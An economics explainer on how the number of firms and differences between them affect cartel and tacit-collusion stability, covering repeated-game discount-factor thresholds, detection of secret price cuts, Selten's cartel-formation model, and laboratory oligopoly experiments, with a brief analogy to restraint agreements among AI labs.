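# How the number and inequality of firms affect the stability of cartels and collusion

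## Cartels, tacit collusion and what holds them together

Competing firms collude when they hold prices above the competitive level, or output below it, under the threat that rivals will retaliate against any firm that deviates. Firms that collude by express agreement form a cartel. The makers of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed, ran a cartel in the early 1990s. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) reprint its allocation of the world market for 1992, which ranged from 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto down to 6,000 tons for Cheil. Tacit collusion produces a similar result without communication or an express agreement. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may each learn, by watching the other's price board, that the other matches any price cut within the hour, and both may then keep their prices high.

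Competition law treats cartels and tacit collusion very differently. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 81 of the European treaty (now Article 101) ban cartels. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* that tacit collusion comes up almost only in merger control, where an authority asks whether a merger would make it easier. The economics of the two are much more similar, because no court will enforce an illegal cartel's contract against a member that cheats. The lysine producers therefore depended, as the petrol stations do, on each firm finding it worthwhile to go along.

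### Why every firm is tempted

Suppose two firms make an identical product at a cost of €1 a unit, and buyers take 81 units minus one for every euro of the price. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) used these numbers in a laboratory market. At a price of €1 the firms earn nothing. At €41 buyers take 40 units and the firms together earn €1,600, the most this market can yield, or €800 each if split evenly.

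Now suppose one firm charges €40.99. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, so that firm sells all 40 units and earns just under €1,600, twice what it earned before, while its rival earns nothing. If the firms compete only once, either can gain by undercutting any shared price above cost, so the only price at which neither can gain by changing its price is €1. This is Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices and buyers go to the cheapest. The incentive resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

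### When the future outweighs the temptation

Most firms meet the same rivals again and again. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, modelled this as a "supergame", an endless sequence of ordinary games between the same players. He looked for outcomes that each player would stick to out of self-interest, without outside enforcement.

The standard strategy in such a game is simple. Each firm charges the collusive price as long as every firm has always done so; after any deviation, all of them compete for ever. Economists call it a grim trigger. To see when it works, write C for a firm's profit per period from collusion, D for its profit in the one period in which it deviates, and P for its profit per period during the punishment. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to profit one period from now. Colluding for ever is worth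 C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Deviating is worth D now and P in every later period. So collusion holds if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest discount factor at which collusion is an equilibrium. The higher it is, the harder collusion is to sustain. With C = 800, D = 1,600 and P = 0, the critical discount factor is 800/1,600, or one half. The size of the market does not affect it, because a market ten times as large multiplies all three profits by ten.

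The punishment also has to be believable. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in the report to the European Commission from which the 2007 chapter grew, argue that the punishment must cost the deviating firm enough to deter it, and that the other firms must find it in their interest to carry it out. A return to competition meets the second condition in a narrow sense, since no firm can gain by charging more than cost while its rival charges cost. But it also hurts the punisher. In the example, the honest firm gives up €800 a period for ever to discipline the other, and both would be better off if they resumed colluding. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games the prospect of such renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. Firms can also punish more harshly than the grim trigger, with a temporary price war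 below the normal level or with measures aimed at one firm. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted rival's ships.

A more basic limit is that the inequality shows when firms could collude but not whether they will, because competing in every period is also an equilibrium of the same game. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, notes that repeated-game theory assumes that firms share an understanding and covers only whether they will stick to it. If one firm's trigger is $100 and its rival's is $101, the rival reads the $100 price as cheating and a price war starts at once, though neither meant to cheat. Farrell suspects that reaching an understanding is more often the obstacle than keeping it. Cartels have an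 advantage over tacit collusion here because their members can talk. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, finds a compatible result in a model where firms know that rivals will at least match a price rise but not who should lead or at what price. The price settles above the competitive level but below the best the firms could sustain.

### What goes into the discount factor

The discount factor depends partly on the interest rate. A firm that can borrow and lend at a rate R per period should value a euro next period at 1/(1 + R) today, so a yearly rate of 10% gives a yearly discount factor of about 0.91. The threshold of one half corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period, which few firms face.

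The length of the period matters as much. If firms fix their prices for T periods at a time, a deviating firm enjoys its gain for all T periods before its rivals can retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues show that this raises the discount factor two firms need to sustain collusion from 1/2 to the T-th root of 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.91 a year, collusion survives if prices stay fixed for seven years but fails at eight. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to discourage collusion among its suppliers, because fewer and larger contracts put more at stake in each auction and postpone any retaliation.

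The third ingredient is the chance that the game ends. If a market has only an even chance of surviving each year, the firm's weight on next year's profit falls from 0.91 to about 0.45, and the two firms can no longer collude. Innovation has a similar effect, because a firm that may lose its position to a rival's breakthrough has less to fear from a later price war. Growth makes collusion easier to sustain because it makes future profits larger than today's, as long as it attracts no new firms. If everyone knows which period is the last, then in strict theory collusion unravels. Nobody can punish a deviation in the last period, so all the firms deviate in it. That leaves nothing to protect in the period before, so they deviate then too, and so on back to the start.

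On these numbers, ordinary interest rates almost never stop two firms from colluding. If real agreements between a few firms often collapse, the cause must be slow detection of cheating, an uncertain future, the number of firms or the differences between them.

### Choosing quantities instead of prices

In many industries firms decide how much to produce, and the market then sets the price, which is called Cournot competition. In the market above, the outcomes for two firms are as follows.

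| Outcome | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly (full collusion) | 20 | €41 | €800 |
| Cournot competition, no collusion | 26.7 | €27.67 | €711 |
| Competitive level (also Bertrand, no collusion) | 40 | €1 | €0 |

The middle row is a Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each firm limits its output because selling more lowers the price of everything it sells, but it ignores the harm to its rival and so produces more than its share of the joint monopoly output. With n firms in this market, each produces 80/(2n) under joint monopoly, 80/(n + 1) in the Cournot equilibrium and 80/n at the competitive level.

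Deviating is less profitable when firms choose quantities. If one firm keeps to 20 units, the other does best by producing 30, which lowers the price to €31 and earns the deviating firm €900 instead of €800. Punishment is also milder, because each firm still earns €711 after a return to Cournot competition. The critical discount factor is (900 − 800)/(900 − 711), or about 0.53, against 0.50 with price competition. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that theory gives no simple ranking of the two forms of competition, because choosing quantities reduces both the gain from deviating and the severity of punishment. In this example the two effects nearly cancel.

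Experimenters often report this trade-off as the Friedman index, (C − P)/(D − C), which is the gain from collusion over competition divided by the gain from deviating. Here it is 89/100, or 0.89. The critical discount factor equals 1/(1 + index), so a higher index makes collusion easier to sustain.

### Reaching terms, detecting cheating, punishing it

The model so far assumes that firms see a deviation at once. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed the opposite. He took it for granted that firms wish to collude and argued that they often fail because policing an agreement is a problem of information. In his account, a cartel has to agree on terms, detect secret breaches and respond to them, but he focused almost entirely on detection. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, note that he never made clear how firms reach an agreement or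 exactly what they do to a firm that cheats.

Agreeing on terms is harder than the single price in the example suggests, because buyers differ in the size and urgency of their orders, so the firms must agree on a structure of prices. Larger groups plausibly find it harder to agree because there are more firms to satisfy, but Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economists have written little about this. Unequal firms also want different terms. For example, a firm with low costs prefers a lower price than its high-cost rivals do.

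Carlton and Peltzman use dice to explain how cartel members detect cheating. Six sellers charge the same price, and each of 60 buyers rolls a die every week to choose among them. A seller expects ten sales a week but will often get seven or thirteen by chance, so low sales do not prove that anyone has cheated, and a hasty accusation may start a costly price war. With four sellers instead of six, average sales rise to 15 and the random swings shrink from about 29% of the average to 22% (percentages calculated from their set-up), so cheating can be detected sooner. Inequality can also make detection easier. If three of the six sellers merge, the large firm can tell more easily when a small one is stealing its customers.

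Stigler also expected collusion to hold against small buyers and fail against large ones, because a firm that gives secret discounts to many customers is more likely to be caught. If a rival has a 1% chance of discovering each discount, a firm that gives it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being caught, and with 1,000 customers discovery is almost certain. He expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because the published bids let the cartel see any price cut.

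Poor information raises the discount factor that firms need to sustain collusion. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues take from Jean Tirole, demand vanishes with some probability in each period, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or a rival has cut its price. With a 20% chance of such a shock, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.625 instead of 0.5, and with a chance above one half, no discount factor is high enough. Firms in this model do better with price wars of limited length than with a grim trigger, because demand shocks will start some wars even when no firm has cheated.

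Stigler thought that cheating tends to disappear once rivals see it and match it, but this assumes that they are able to match it. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) starts from the point that limited capacity reduces both what a firm can gain by undercutting and how severely its rivals can punish it. If capacity shifts from the small firms to one large one, the large firm gains more from deviating and the others have less capacity to punish it with. Having more firms also weakens discipline, because each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose.

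### Two meanings of "stable"

Economists use "stability" to mean either that firms keep to an agreement, which the critical discount factor measures, or that they want to join it. A firm that stays out benefits from the higher price without restricting its own output, so it may earn more than the members. An agreement can therefore fall apart even if no member would gain from cheating in the repeated game, because each firm would rather let the others restrict output. Members may also all cheat on an agreement that every firm gains from joining.

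Some frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available, have discussed slowing down. A restraint agreement among them, meaning an agreement to slow, limit or delay the development of more capable models, would, like a cartel, need terms, a way to detect breaches, a response to them, and members who prefer being in to being out. The older literature suggests that research is a difficult subject for such an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues judged collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because firms can hardly monitor one another's projects, the results are uncertain and the time lags are long. Stigler gave "directions of research" as his example of a subject on which rivals have no clear common policy to agree on. Both had in mind firms colluding for profit under the threat of competition law. Labs that negotiate openly, or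 that also fear what their own products might do, could face different incentives.

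## Why more firms should make collusion harder

Ivaldi and colleagues' survey of what helps or hinders collusion starts with the number of competitors. If colluding firms split the monopoly profit equally, each gets half when there are two firms but only a tenth when there are ten. This smaller share is only a small part of why more firms make collusion harder. A larger group also has more trouble telling cheating from bad luck and trusting every member, and each firm has more to gain by staying out of the cartel.

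### A smaller share of the same profit

Suppose n equal firms are in Bertrand competition in a market whose highest joint profit is M per period. If they collude, each earns C = M/n. As with two firms, a firm that deviates earns almost M for one period and nothing afterwards, so D = M and P = 0. The critical discount factor is therefore (D − C)/(D − P) = (M − M/n)/M = 1 − 1/n.

For Cournot competition, we define A as the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of a unit (€80 in the previous section's market), and we assume that each extra unit lowers the price by €1.

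- Under joint monopoly the firms sell A/2 units at a margin of A/2, so each earns C = A²/(4n).
- Without collusion each firm sells A/(n + 1) units at a margin of A/(n + 1), so P = A²/(n + 1)².
- If one firm deviates, the other n − 1 still sell A(n − 1)/(2n) units, which leaves it a gap of A(n + 1)/(2n). It does best to sell half that number of units, which also gives it a margin of half the gap, so D = A²(n + 1)²/(16n²).

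Then D − C = A²(n − 1)²/(16n²), and D − P is that expression times (n² + 6n + 1)/(n + 1)². Dividing D − C by D − P gives a critical discount factor of (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1). The last two columns below show the thresholds as the highest interest rate per period at which the firms can still hold the monopoly price.

| Firms | Threshold, Bertrand | Threshold, Cournot | Highest interest rate, Bertrand | Highest interest rate, Cournot |
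|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 33% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 25% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 11% | 33% |

Both thresholds rise with each additional firm and approach 1, so adding firms makes collusion harder. But at an interest rate of 10% a year, with prices that change only once a year, up to 11 firms can collude under Bertrand competition and up to 37 under Cournot competition. If prices change every month, the Bertrand limit rises to 126. A group of 126 petrol stations could not plausibly hold up a price without communicating, so something other than discounting must set the limit in practice.

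Slow reactions and an uncertain future reduce the number of firms that can collude, but only when they are severe. At the same 10% rate, two Bertrand competitors can collude even if their prices stay fixed for seven years at a time. The limit is four years with three firms, three years with four and one year with ten. A blog post, *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015), derives the threshold (1 − 1/n)/(1 − α) for a market that ends with probability α after each period. If the market has a 20% chance of ending each year, three firms can collude at a 10% interest rate and four cannot. This result, which is close to the limit of three or four that many people expect, depends on yearly pricing. With monthly prices and the same yearly risk, 38 firms could collude.

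Under Cournot competition, firms whose discount factor is below the threshold can still collude at a price below the monopoly level. With a discount factor of 0.5, ten firms cannot sustain the monopoly price of €41, but they can sustain about €25, compared with €8 without collusion. Two firms with the same discount factor can sustain about €40. Under Bertrand competition, firms below the threshold cannot sustain any collusive price, because lowering the price shrinks C and D in the same proportion and leaves the threshold unchanged.

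The Cournot thresholds assume a mild punishment, but collusion can also be harder for larger groups when the punishment is harsher. In a stick-and-carrot scheme, firms punish cheating by overproducing for a while, and they resume colluding only once everyone has taken part. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012) studied this scheme for a group that colludes while an outside firm always plays its best short-term response. Larger groups could credibly threaten harsher punishments, yet they still found cooperation harder to sustain.

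### When an extra firm strengthens the threat

The formulas above let every firm expand its output without limit. In *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, Brock and Scheinkman (1985) gave each firm a fixed capacity and found that the best price a cartel can enforce can rise or fall as firms join. An additional firm lowers everyone's share of the collusive profit, but it also adds capacity, which makes a price war more costly to every firm. Fonseca and Normann (2013) explain that a cartel is stronger the more profit its members lose when it breaks, so it is weak if the industry can produce barely more than a monopolist would sell.

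In the set-up that Compte and colleagues use, adding a firm can make collusion easier. In one example, a hundred buyers each want one unit and will pay at most €1, production costs nothing, and each firm can serve only 34 buyers. Three colluding firms earn €33.33 each. A firm that undercuts gains only 67 cents, but a price war also costs it little, because its two rivals can serve only 68 buyers and leave it the other 32, worth €32. The critical discount factor is 0.33. With a fourth firm, any three firms can serve the whole market, so a price war wipes out all profit. The critical discount factor falls to 0.26, even though each firm's collusive profit drops to €25. With a fifth firm, the critical discount factor rises to 0.41.

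Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, point to other standard models of oligopoly in which larger groups need less patience to collude, and conclude that theory gives no general relationship between group size and the critical discount factor. The claim that more firms make collusion harder therefore depends on an assumption about capacity, which an authority would have to check in each industry. It holds where firms have plenty of spare capacity, as in the table.

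The effect of the number of firms also depends on whether they meet in several markets, an analysis economists usually trace to Bernheim and Whinston (1990). If the same identical firms meet in two identical markets, nothing changes, because a firm that deviates will do so in both at once, doubling both its gain and its later loss. Meeting in several markets can help firms collude if one market is easier to collude in than the other. Suppose firms 1 and 2 are alone in market A and share market B with firm 3, each market yields €1,600 a period, and all firms have a discount factor of 0.6. Collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 with two firms and 0.67 with three, so market B on its own would be competitive. But firms 1 and 2 are more patient than collusion in market A requires, so they can let firm 3 take 40% of market B, just enough to keep it from undercutting, and accept 30%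 each. Each of them then earns €1,280 a period from the two markets together, a present value of €3,200, which matches what it would get by undercutting in both. Counting the firms in market B alone would therefore overstate how hard it is to collude there.

### Cheating that looks like bad luck

Secret price cuts, the problem Stigler raised, are harder to detect in larger groups. In the previous section's dice example, which has 60 buyers a week, suppose one seller wins six extra customers with a secret discount. If there are two sellers, the honest one loses six of its usual 30 sales, while chance typically moves its sales by about four. With four sellers, each honest one loses two of its usual 15, while chance typically moves its sales by more than three. With ten sellers, each honest one loses less than one of its usual six, too little to distinguish from normal weekly variation.

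The argument assumes that each firm sees only its own sales. If every firm could see everyone's sales, cheating would be easier to spot in a larger group. With ten sellers, for example, a cheater's sales would jump from six to twelve, while chance moves them by only about two. Having more firms therefore makes cheating harder to detect mainly where rivals' sales and prices are hidden.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how firms could collude without seeing one another's output. In their model each firm knows its own output and sees one market price, which also moves with unobserved shifts in demand. When the price falls below an agreed trigger, all firms return to Cournot output for a fixed number of periods and then resume colluding. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely. The scheme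 is an equilibrium when, for every firm at its agreed output, the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from a likelier price war.

In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The firms know that weak demand was the cause, but they go through with the war because each would have reason to overproduce if low prices had no consequences. Green and Porter concluded that repeated price wars, which many had taken as evidence of failed attempts at a cartel, may instead be part of how a working cartel holds together. The model suits industries where firms sell a uniform product and learn little about each other's sales, but not markets where buyers award a few large contracts by publicly opened bids.

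More firms make collusion harder partly because each firm is more tempted to overproduce. A firm with a small share loses little from the lower price. At the joint monopoly output in the €81 market, one more unit adds about €20 to the profit of one of two firms but €36 to that of one of ten. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that the best output a trigger-price cartel can choose never falls as firms join and reaches the Cournot level in the limit, which is also the competitive level when there are very many firms.

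The other effect appears in Tirole's model of vanishing demand from the previous section. If demand vanishes with probability α, extending the two-firm case to n firms gives a threshold discount factor of (1 − 1/n)/(1 − α), the same expression as for a market that may end. With a 20% chance of a shock, this threshold is 0.63 for two firms, 0.83 for three and 0.94 for four. Five firms cannot collude however patient they are, because collusion is impossible once the chance of a shock reaches 1/n. A lower interest rate cannot remove this limit of four firms, but the limit depends on the strong assumption that demand disappears entirely and firms learn nothing else about their rivals.

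Laboratory evidence supports the emphasis on monitoring more than it supports Green and Porter's temporary price wars. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, an experiment that compared theories of this kind, found that monitoring was a key factor in collusion, while better information about demand did not help participants collude and sometimes made it harder. Participants' behaviour fitted permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

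### Trusting every rival at once

Competing forever is also an equilibrium, so each firm has to guess which outcome its rivals expect. Economists call this strategic uncertainty, and it can prevent a larger group from colluding even where the critical discount factor does not change with the number of firms.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann built an experiment around that distinction. In one version, each player earns 14 if all cooperate and 10 if all defect, while a lone defector earns 18 and a lone cooperator earns 6. These payoffs are the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine, so the critical discount factor is always (18 − 14)/(18 − 10), or 0.5. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to strategic uncertainty.

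A calculation with these payoffs shows how fast the risk grows. Assume, as in a separate experiment by Boczoń and colleagues (2024), that cooperation succeeds only if every player cooperates, so a single defector leaves each cooperator with 6. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between a grim trigger and always defecting. If all the others play the grim trigger, playing it too is worth 140 and defecting is worth 108. If even one of them defects, the grim trigger is worth 96 and defecting is worth 100. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all the others cooperate is above one in nine.

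With one rival, the player needs to think the rival is at least 11% likely to cooperate. With three rivals who decide independently, the minimum is 48% for each, and with nine it is 78%. More patience helps less here than it did with the thresholds. Even at a discount factor of 0.99, a player with nine rivals needs to think each one is at least 60% likely to cooperate.

The number of firms matters less when something ties rivals' choices together. If a firm expects its rivals to act alike, perhaps because they all follow the same industry custom or price leader, 11% is enough however many rivals there are.

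### Four are few and six are many

A cartel may fail to form even if it could detect every breach and enforce every promise. Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973) rules out cheating by assumption to study which firms join. In the model, identical firms with constant unit costs face linear demand and move in three stages.

1. Each firm decides whether to take part in cartel bargaining, without knowing what the others will decide.
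2. Each participant proposes a group of firms and an output quota for each member. If every member of a group has proposed the same quotas, they become binding.
3. All the firms choose their outputs at once. Members cannot exceed their quotas, and outsiders produce whatever they like.

In the €81 market, a cartel of all n firms sells 40 units at €41, and each member earns €1,600/n. If one firm stays out and the others still form a cartel, they do best to keep their joint quota at 40 units. The outsider then sells 20 units and the price falls to €21. The outsider earns €400 however many firms are in the cartel, whereas a member's share shrinks as the cartel grows.

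| Firms | Profit per firm if all join | Profit of a single outsider | Profit per firm without a cartel | Probability that a cartel forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €533 | €400 | €400 | 1 |
| 4 | €400 | €400 | €256 | 1 |
| 5 | €320 | €400 | €178 | 0.22 |
| 6 | €267 | €400 | €131 | 0.013 |

With four firms, a firm that expects the others to join earns the same whether it joins or stays out, and all four join. With five or more, it earns more by staying out. In Selten's solution, which treats equal firms alike, each of five firms enters the bargaining with probability 53%. A cartel that raises profits forms only if at most one of them stays out, which happens 22% of the time. With six firms, each takes part with probability 19%, and a cartel almost never forms.

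The exact line between few and many firms depends on the assumptions. Selten expected a fairly sharp division under other cost and demand curves too, but not always at five firms, and left unequal firms to a more general theory. There are also equilibria in which only some firms join a cartel. With five firms, four could form a cartel and earn €200 each, more than the average of €195 in the symmetric solution. Selten thought firms might well fail to reach this outcome, because no firm has more reason than another to accept the worse role. With ten firms, such a partial cartel has six members, who earn €53.30 each, barely more than the €52.90 they would earn without any cartel.

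The result also depends on what firms can commit to before they know who will join. If all five could commit to forming a cartel only if everyone signed, a firm that stayed out would earn €178 instead of €400, so it would do better to join and earn €320. The same holds for any number of firms, because each firm always earns more in a full cartel than under Cournot competition. Selten's rules do not allow that commitment. A firm can therefore stay out knowing that the other four will still form a cartel, because they would earn €200 each in it and only €178 each by competing.

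## Laboratory evidence that two firms are few and four are many

The theories in the previous section disagree about how many firms can collude. At ordinary interest rates, the critical discount factor implies that eleven or more can, while Selten's model puts the limit at four. Experiments can help because the experimenter sets demand and costs, and so knows how much the firms would produce under competition and under collusion. Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, points out that researchers studying real industries rarely have these benchmarks. Even when they can show that a price is too high, they may be unable to tell tacit collusion from a secret cartel.

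### Two to five firms

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran the best-known test, in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*. Each of their 84 participants played one firm in a Cournot market, where the price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1. There were six markets of each size, from two to five firms. Participants faced the same rivals for 25 rounds, knew the number of rounds in advance, and could not communicate.

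The table shows how much the firms produced compared with the Cournot equilibrium, averaged over all rounds. The prices are calculated from that ratio. Full collusion would have given a price of 50.5 in every market.

| Firms | Actual output / Cournot output | Average price | Cournot price | Collusive markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 41.3 | 34.0 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 0 of 6 |
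| 4 | 0.98 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 0 of 6 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 0 of 6 |

The last column shows whether each market's output was closest to the collusive, Cournot or competitive level. On average, the duopolies' output was a little under halfway from the Cournot level to the fully collusive level. In strict theory they should not have colluded at all, because everyone knew which round was last.

In the title, "few" means only that two firms sometimes collude, as four of the six duopolies did not. "Many" means that four firms produced about as much as self-interested firms would in a single round, which still left the price about 21 above the cost of a unit. Selten's "4 are few and 6 are many" is a different claim, about whether firms join a cartel with binding quotas.

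Six markets of each size is a small sample. If a third of all four-firm markets colluded, as a third of the duopolies did, a sample of six would still include no collusive market about one time in eleven. The evidence for a difference between the duopolies and all 18 larger markets is much stronger, because on the same assumption the chance that none of the 18 would collude is less than one in a thousand. Huck and colleagues did not offer their count as a rule for real industries, and their experiment was a special case in which equal firms met for 25 rounds and could not talk.

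### What the wider literature finds

Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, pooled 140 publications that reported oligopoly experiments. To compare prices and quantities from different designs, he placed each result on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at full collusion. For example, in an experiment that Fouraker and Siegel published in 1963, three sellers would together produce 60 units at the competitive level, 45 in the Cournot equilibrium and 30 under full collusion. They produced 48.1, which is 40% of the way from 60 to 30. Engel saw little reason to worry that journals had favoured studies with the expected result.

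This scale suits antitrust authorities, who care about how far prices are above the competitive level, but it can mislead about how the number of firms affects collusion. The three sellers score 40% although they were hardly colluding, since they produced slightly more than the Cournot amount. With linear demand and constant unit costs, n firms that produce exactly the Cournot output score 2/(n + 1), or 67% with two firms, 50% with three and 40% with four. The score therefore falls as firms are added even if no group colludes. The table above avoids this problem by measuring output relative to the Cournot level.

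Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis with two experiments with 368 participants in total. They found that tacit collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether the firms are equal or unequal. Earlier studies had failed to confirm the drop from three to four. In a thesis two years earlier, Horstmann had instead reported that markets with three and four firms are equally competitive, and had called this an important result for merger control.

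The thesis and the article both describe a meta-analysis and two experiments, one with equal and one with unequal firms, so a new design does not seem to explain the change. The difference between three and four firms may be too small to measure reliably. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's summary of the article supports this reading. By their account, its meta-analysis separates duopolies from markets with three or four firms, while the ranking of three above four comes from its own experiments. The evidence for a drop after three firms therefore comes mostly from one team's data, whereas many studies support the drop after two.

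In most of the other experiments that Hanaki and Masiliūnas review, duopolies are the most collusive, under both Bertrand and Cournot competition. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran Cournot markets with two, four and six firms and found that tacit collusion was easier with two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) compared markets of two and three firms and also found more collusion with two, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers in their sample.

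### Twelve hundred rounds

Real rivals meet for much longer than 25 rounds, and four firms may only need more time to collude. *From Imitation to Collusion*, a 2015 paper by Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck and colleagues, tested the same kind of market over 1,200 periods. Participants did not know how profits depended on output, but after every period they saw what each firm had produced and earned.

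This information makes markets more competitive at first. All firms receive the same price, so as long as the price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. Participants who copy the most successful firm therefore raise their output, and total output moves towards the competitive level. The markets, which had two or three firms, became very competitive within 50 periods. After about 100 periods output began to fall, and it eventually went well below the Cournot level.

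Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment with two and four firms, in a comment with the same title. They used the demand and cost of the 2004 experiment, with four-second periods and six markets of each size. Over the last 400 periods, the duopolists produced 29.3 units each, again 0.89 of the Cournot equilibrium output of 33. Firms in groups of four produced 22.2 units each, still above the Cournot output of 19.8, and earned 222 each per period, compared with 392 at Cournot output.

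Output in the four-firm markets fell at first, but the decline stopped after about 600 periods, so another 1,200 periods might not have lowered it further. The authors conclude that "four remain many".

Individual markets behaved very differently from the averages. Three of the six duopolies reached the joint monopoly output and held it, while the other three settled near the Cournot level. Among the four-firm markets, three stayed near the competitive level, and only one came close to the joint monopoly output, around period 800, before returning to the Cournot level. Having fewer firms seems to make full collusion more likely, rather than moving every market slightly toward it. An authority that expects a merger to raise prices by the average amount in such experiments would be wrong about most individual markets.

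### Numbers or incentives

In all of these experiments, changing the number of firms also changed what each firm could gain from colluding or deviating. In a standard Cournot market the Friedman index, which is higher when collusion is easier to sustain, is 0.89 with two firms, 0.75 with three and 0.64 with four. Duopolies may collude more because their members have less to gain from deviating, or because two people understand each other more easily. Hanaki and Masiliūnas call the second possibility the pure number effect and designed an experiment to isolate it.

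Each firm's price was 81 minus its own output and minus θ times the total output of its rivals. In a standard market θ is 1. In the modified markets θ was 3/(n − 1), where n is the number of firms, so the price depended on the firm's own output and the average output of its rivals. Every firm then faced the same choices whether it had one, two or three rivals.

| | Standard, 2 firms | Standard, 4 firms | Modified, 2, 3 or 4 firms |
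|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 1 | 3, 1.5 or 1 |
| Collusive output per firm | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Cournot output per firm | 26.7 | 16 | 16 |
| Competitive output per firm | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Friedman index | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also allowed for people's preference for round numbers and options in the middle of a range. In the standard four-firm market the collusive and competitive outputs are 10 and 20, so a participant who picks 10 may be colluding or may just like the number. In the modified markets firms could produce between 8 and 24 units, which the screen labelled 0 to 16, and for half of the participants the labels ran in reverse.

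In the experiment, run in France in 2018, 360 participants played 20 rounds with the same rivals. In the standard markets, duopolies produced 1.02 times the Cournot output and groups of four produced 1.30 times, a highly significant difference in line with the usual result. In the modified markets, the ratios were 0.98 with two firms, 0.99 with three and 1.00 with four, and neither these ratios nor profits differed significantly. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the number effect, the fall in collusion as the number of firms rises, comes from incentives or from the appeal of certain numbers, and that competition policy should focus more on incentives than on market concentration.

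The finding of no effect is fairly precise. In the regression, the difference between two and four firms is 0.019 in the modified markets, with a margin of error (calculated from the reported statistics) from about −0.02 to 0.05. In the standard markets the difference is 0.28. Reversing the labels shifted the ratio by 0.09, several times the 0.019 difference between two and four firms. Participants liked the label 10, which stood for an output of 18 on one scale and 14 on the other.

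Choices varied more widely in the modified duopolies than in groups of four. Participants in the duopolies chose an output closer to the collusive level than to the Cournot level in 5.8 of the 20 rounds, against 3.0 in groups of four, but they also chose very high outputs more often, so average output was the same. One reason choices varied less in groups of four is that the average output of three rivals moves less than the output of a single rival, which gives a firm less reason to respond with an extreme output.

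The experiment reveals little about how the number of firms affects collusion, because the modified duopolies had the incentives of a four-firm market and almost nobody colluded for long at any group size. When two firms already produce the Cournot output on average, there is little collusion for additional firms to disrupt. Giving four firms the more favorable incentives of a duopoly would test whether larger groups can use a good opportunity to collude as well as pairs do.

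Second, a duopoly with θ = 3 is strange because one more unit from the rival lowers a firm's price three times as much as one more unit of its own, as if the single rival counted for three. Full collusion is also different. The firms earn more together when one produces 8 units and the other 16 than when both produce 10, so they would do best by taking turns at the higher output. Requiring each firm to produce at least 8 units reduced the gain from taking turns but did not remove it.

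Public goods experiments, in which people decide how much to pay into a shared pot, offer a parallel to collusion experiments. Isaac and Walker (1988) found that contributions fell when groups grew from four people to ten, but not when each person's return on a contribution was held constant. Later experiments found that larger groups sometimes contribute more. These results do not settle how group size affects collusion because, as Martínez-Martínez and Normann note, a larger group still raises the gain from being the only one who does not contribute, even when the return on a contribution is constant.

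### The same threshold for two players and nine

Martínez-Martínez and Normann, by contrast, used a prisoner's dilemma with the same critical discount factor for every group size and found that cooperation fell steadily, from 57% of the time in pairs to 13% in groups of nine.

Participants could change their choice at any moment, and each game ended at random after 60 seconds on average. They played 21 games in groups that the computer reshuffled each time. A substantial share of games reached full cooperation in groups of two and three, but almost none did in groups of four or more. The gap widened with experience: from the first seven games to the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and by 45 in groups of three, but did not rise in groups of four or more.

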